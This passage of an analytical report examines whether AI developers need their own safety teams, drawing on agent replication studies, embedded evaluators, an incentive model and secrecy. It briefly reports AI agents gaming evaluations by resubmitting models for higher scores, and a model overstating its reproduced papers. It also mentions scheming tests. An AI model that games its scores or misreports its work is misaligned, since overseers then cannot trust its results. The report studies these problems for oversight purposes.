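Finally, a developer has to know what to ask for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify safety claims that the developer itself makes. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
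2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never tried to do so while the company was using it internally.
4. The company would detect any reasoning aimed at subversion.

A developer can hire testers to help with the second claim, but it can hardly make the first unless its staff know in detail what the training rewarded.

### The case for doing without one

Much outside research now comes with code that ordinary engineers can run. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found released code for 77% of the 687 machine-learning papers it checked. The spread of direct preference optimisation among developers that have published few safety papers suggests that a company able to train a chatbot has people who can run such code.

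AI agents can do some of the remaining work. Salunkhe and colleagues asked four AI models to reproduce the central results of 100 papers. The best result was 41% for papers with code, data and trained models, 27% for papers without the trained models, and 15% for papers without code. An attempt cost $12.21 on average, and each confirmed reproduction cost $66. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so the best agents can probably do better. In Hans and Bilionis (2026), *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, an agent working only from the papers' materials matched all 158 of its targets in 12 runs on four papers.

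Agents may also learn some of the judgement that replication requires. Falck and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to direct a coding agent as a researcher would. Faraday did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of tasks that involved replicating a figure from a machine-learning paper.

The most relevant study is by Chen and colleagues, who had AI agents look for ways to correct ten faults in models, including deception and giving in to users' mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing methods, training a model and comparing scores. Experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human one, taking 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so a full run cost up to about $960, excluding computing for training. The human researchers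 were paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours, so one idea could cost $1,200.

The comparison favors the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers could not revise theirs. But a method that works is useful to a developer even if the comparison was unfair. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which suggests that agents may not need expert guidance on problems like these.

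Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which raised that version's alignment score to 65%. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet was working specifically to raise that score, and the early version had already had some alignment training, so the result doesn't show that an agent could replace most of Anthropic's alignment work.

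Outside evaluators could take over much of the testing. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to an employee's, as described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them have workspace in Anthropic's offices. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a similar four-month project with six staff at OpenAI. Evaluators inside a company can examine a model during training, when some of the most serious problems may arise. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model would miss these problems.

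Governments can also supply or require some of the expertise. A US government centre has carried out more than 40 evaluations since 2024, and The Next Web reports that new agreements give it early access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. Three states have laws on developers' safety frameworks, and the policy group ARI (2026) wants Congress to set minimum standards for these frameworks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes legislation requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. If a law specified which tests to run and which results were acceptable, a developer would have less to decide for itself.

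A developer could also wait until it needed safety expertise, then hire a few specialists or buy a small safety company. This would be faster than building expertise from nothing, but it would still give the developer a safety team, so it is only an argument for not maintaining a team before it is needed. Drug companies' experience suggests caution about acquisitions, because few inventors stayed after a takeover.

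### What agents and evaluators can't yet replace

Agents need tests to improve on, and no test exists for a fault that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues' agents had three to five tests of each fault, and when they had only one, their methods did not carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

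Someone also has to check the agents' work. In the RECLAIM experiment, one model reported reproducing 43 papers, but the auditor confirmed only 10. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. Other AI models did most of the checking in both studies, so a developer may not need many people for this. But people designed the checks, and a developer with no safety expertise might not know whether a published set of checks suited its own model.

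The hardest task is deciding what good test results mean. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that nobody can directly measure whether a very advanced AI is aligned, so researchers have to use substitutes such as honesty tests and then judge how relevant the results are. If AI agents did this badly, they could produce a convincing but false argument that a dangerous model was safe, even without trying to deceive anyone. The paper acknowledges that human researchers make such errors too, so a strong team would reduce this risk without removing it.

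To stay independent, evaluators shouldn't design the safeguards they will later judge, so a developer still needs someone to fix the problems they find. The Council on Foreign Relations describes people who can test advanced models in a scientifically valid way as the scarcest resource for a US regulator. It also notes that companies usually decide how much access evaluators get. Even OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors give them less than the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

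### What if a developer understands a technique and declines it?

A developer with excellent safety researchers might still reject a technique because it would delay a release or make the model less useful. Much of the benefit would go to people who pay the developer nothing, such as those a criminal might otherwise use the model to attack.

Suppose a technique would be worth B to everyone if the developer used it well. The developer's staff can achieve a fraction q of that benefit, and the developer receives a share s of whatever they achieve, for instance through customers' trust. Using the technique costs c in money and lost time. A developer that cares only about profit will adopt it if

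sqB > c

If sB is less than c, the developer will decline even with a perfect team (q = 1). The table uses invented numbers to show the developer's net gain from a technique that is worth $200 million to everyone and costs $10 million.

| Developer's share of the benefit | Weak team (achieves half the benefit) | Strong team (achieves all of it) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | −$7 million | −$4 million |
| 8% | −$2 million | +$6 million |

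The developer adopts the technique only if it has both a strong team and the larger share. Capacity and incentive are therefore complements in this example, and hiring safety researchers achieves nothing if the developer has too little reason to listen to them. Society loses in the other three cases, because even a weak team would have produced $100 million of benefit for $10 million. A strong team could also help by making the technique cheaper. If it cut the cost to $5 million, the developer would adopt the technique even with a 3% share.

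Incentives are the main difference between this case and the econometric studies, which mostly measured sales of new products, patents or productivity. A manufacturer that can turn a licence into a better product has an obvious reason to do so, because it earns money from it. An AI developer may have no such reason to adopt outside safety research, so a low rate of adoption doesn't show that it lacked the ability. A high rate among developers with large safety teams wouldn't show that the teams caused the adoption either, since a company that cares about safety would probably both hire more safety researchers and accept more inconvenience.

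Competition can weaken the incentive further. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, and thinks an unregulated race for customers and investment is likely to produce the worst outcomes. Amodei argues that competition can also encourage responsible practices. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but it describes a plausible way for a developer to gain from safety work that mainly protects others.

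Capacity is unlikely to be the only constraint. xAI was able to run an outside honesty test and still released a coding model that failed the company's own limit. When a technique also improves the product, developers have more incentive to use it, so a lack of skill is more likely to be what holds them back.

### When developers keep safety research secret

A developer can't use outside research that its rivals don't publish. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a blog post from about mid-2025, collected evidence that the largest developers keep some of theirs private:

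- At OpenAI, former employee Calvin French-Owen wrote that most safety work went unpublished. Researcher Leo Gao said that the company published most of its research on risks to human survival. Both could be right, because French-Owen was mainly describing work on practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm.
- Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to the Financial Times. The policy was not specific to safety.
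- At Anthropic, a researcher described staff as generally very free to publish, but said that teams weighed the value of a paper against the effort of writing it.

Much of this is anecdotal, and there are good reasons not to publish. Researchers are busy, and a paper on how to get around a model's safeguards could help criminals. But the post also suggests commercial motives, though it offers little direct evidence for them. A developer might want to be known as the only safe one, or might hide a technique that is too expensive to use so that nobody can criticise the developer for not using it.

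There is firmer evidence that competition affects what outsiders can learn about safety. METR could publish the main conclusions of its 2026 assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted evidence was about the pace of research, not an alignment technique, but developers could have the same reason to withhold some safety techniques, because those techniques also make models more useful.

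Secrecy makes published research less complete and harder to judge. If a developer publishes a technique but not its failed attempts to use it in a product, others may repeat the failure. Developers may never write up the many small engineering improvements that make a technique work. Outside researchers have to guess what the companies have already done, so some will duplicate it and others may neglect a problem because they wrongly assume a company is working on it.

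*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that secrecy about safety research could force each developer to build its own safety team. A team that had developed a technique itself would understand it better, and money spent on this work would not go towards making models more powerful. But developers would have to repeat each other's research, and a company could choose not to do it.

The argument from secrecy doesn't rest on complementarity either. If outside research and a safety team are complements, a developer with less outside research to use has less reason to have a team. Secrecy gives it more reason only if the team can replace the missing research and a law or its customers still require it to reach some level of safety. Secrecy could, however, strengthen the case from complementarity in one way. The post quotes a former OpenAI employee who said that breakthroughs tend to spread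 informally, and a developer with its own safety researchers is more likely to hear about them.

### Which findings from other industries apply to AI?

| Finding | Does it apply to AI safety? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with some in-house research tend to gain more from knowledge they buy | Probably, but "some" could be a small team | Someone has to choose and adapt techniques, though agents now do part of this |
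| Development skills can matter more than discovery | Probably | Making a published method work in a commercial model is largely engineering |
| A firm can lose a skill when it stops doing the work | Plausibly | Testing and interpreting models takes practice, but the best evidence comes from patent work |
| A seller may keep its best projects and license the rest | Partly | Developers give papers away, but they can keep their most valuable results secret |
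| Firms doing both make more sales from new products | No | Sales don't measure harm that a technique prevents |
| Contract research or outside sources stop helping beyond a certain point | Not the exact figures | They depend on the industry, the measure and often the formula |

The drug industry is the closest comparison in one way, because drug companies that buy outside research also have to judge uncertain science. But a new drug must pass trials before anyone can sell it, and regulators decide whether the results are good enough. AI has no tests that are as widely accepted, so the developer has to judge more for itself. Drug companies in the 1990s also couldn't hire AI agents for $4 an hour, so even a reliable estimate of complementarity from that period might overstate how many researchers an AI developer needs today.

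### How strong a team does each kind of work need?

No study has tested this classification, which follows from the evidence on agents, evaluators and reported adoption.

| Work | Team needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a ready-made safety classifier | Hardly any | It can run alongside the model without retraining it |
| Preference training with published code | Hardly any | The engineers who train the chatbot can do it |
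| Running published tests | Small and competent | The code is available, but someone has to notice if the model recognises the test |
| Correcting a fault that several good tests measure | Small and competent | Agents can find methods, and people check for side effects |
| Filtering dangerous material out of training data | Small and competent | Methods exist, but the developer has to decide how much useful knowledge to give up |
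| Commissioning an audit and acting on it | Small and competent | Outsiders do the testing, but can't fix the model and stay independent |
| Finding faults that no test yet covers | Strong | Neither agents nor contractors have a target to work towards |
| Deciding from conflicting evidence whether a very capable model is safe | Strong | The evidence is indirect and experts may disagree about it |

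A developer whose models are well behind the most advanced ones may manage with a small team, because others will already have found and measured many of the faults its models are likely to have. The developer with the most capable model can't rely on others having done this. The team a company needs may also shrink as agents improve, although more capable models could introduce new faults faster than researchers can write tests for them.

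### How could researchers test the claim?

Comparing the leading developers would provide little evidence, because there are only about nine of them and their attitudes to safety differ along with the size of their safety teams. A better study would include smaller companies that adapt open models, and would vary the size of companies' safety teams at random.

Suppose a charity offers to lend companies two safety researchers each for a year. It has enough researchers for half of the companies that apply, and it chooses those companies at random. Since all of them applied, the companies that get researchers should be no keener on safety, on average, than those that don't. A second lottery gives half of each group early access to several safety techniques, with code. These techniques would be unpublished, because every company can already read published ones. The study should keep the delay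 before publication short, especially for a technique that could prevent serious harm.

The two lotteries create the four groups that the definition of complementarity requires, and the payoff to compare across them is the average improvement in companies' safety results.

The study would need three kinds of record:

- Staffing: how many people work on safety at each company, including those it already had, and what they do. Otherwise a company could move its own safety staff to other work when the lent researchers arrive.
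- Adoption: the date on which each technique enters the training or running of a product. Embedded evaluators could take this from internal records, because a company may use a technique for months before announcing it.
- Safety results: private tests by an outside organisation before and after the year. Companies should not see the tests in advance, so that they can't train their models to pass them.

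The researchers would also have to separate ability from willingness. Before the lotteries, each company would state the greatest cost and delay it would accept for each kind of technique. At the end, every company with access to the techniques would try to apply them to a test copy of its model, even if it had decided not to use them in a product. A company that fails lacks capacity, while one that succeeds but leaves the technique out of its product lacks the incentive. The earlier statements are needed because the lent researchers might persuade managers to care more about safety, which would be a real benefit but different from helping the company use outside research.

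The sample would have to be fairly large. If improvements in companies' safety scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a study of 60 companies could reliably detect only complementarity of about 22 points or more, and a study of 200 could detect about 12 points or more. The results might not apply to the largest developers, whose models can have faults that smaller models don't.

For those developers, researchers could look for chance events that change the size of a team. For example, some governments ration skilled-worker visas by lottery, so two developers might offer jobs to equally good safety researchers and only one recruit might be allowed to start. Such cases would be rare, and a rich company could hire someone else or let the recruit work abroad.

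The charity could also give some companies AI agents and automated checks instead of lending them the two researchers. If those companies applied the techniques as well as the companies that borrowed researchers, a developer could rely on outside research with far fewer safety researchers of its own.
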